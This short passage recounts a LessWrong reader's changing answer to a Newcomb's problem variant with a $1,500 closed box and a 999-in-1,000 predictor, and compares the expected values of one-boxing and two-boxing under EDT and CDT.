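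One reader of the LessWrong post was asked a question of this kind after saying that he would never risk a million dollars for an extra thousand. Another reader asked what he would do if the closed box held $1,500 and the predictor had been right 999 times out of 1,000. He first said he would take both boxes, then reversed himself and said he would take only the closed one. At that accuracy, one-boxing is worth $1,498.50 under EDT and two-boxing $1,001.50. Under CDT, he would need to be more than two-thirds sure that his choice affected the contents to justify one-boxing. His reason for one-boxing was that committing to it seems advantageous if the predictor is reasonably reliable, not that he suspected cheating.
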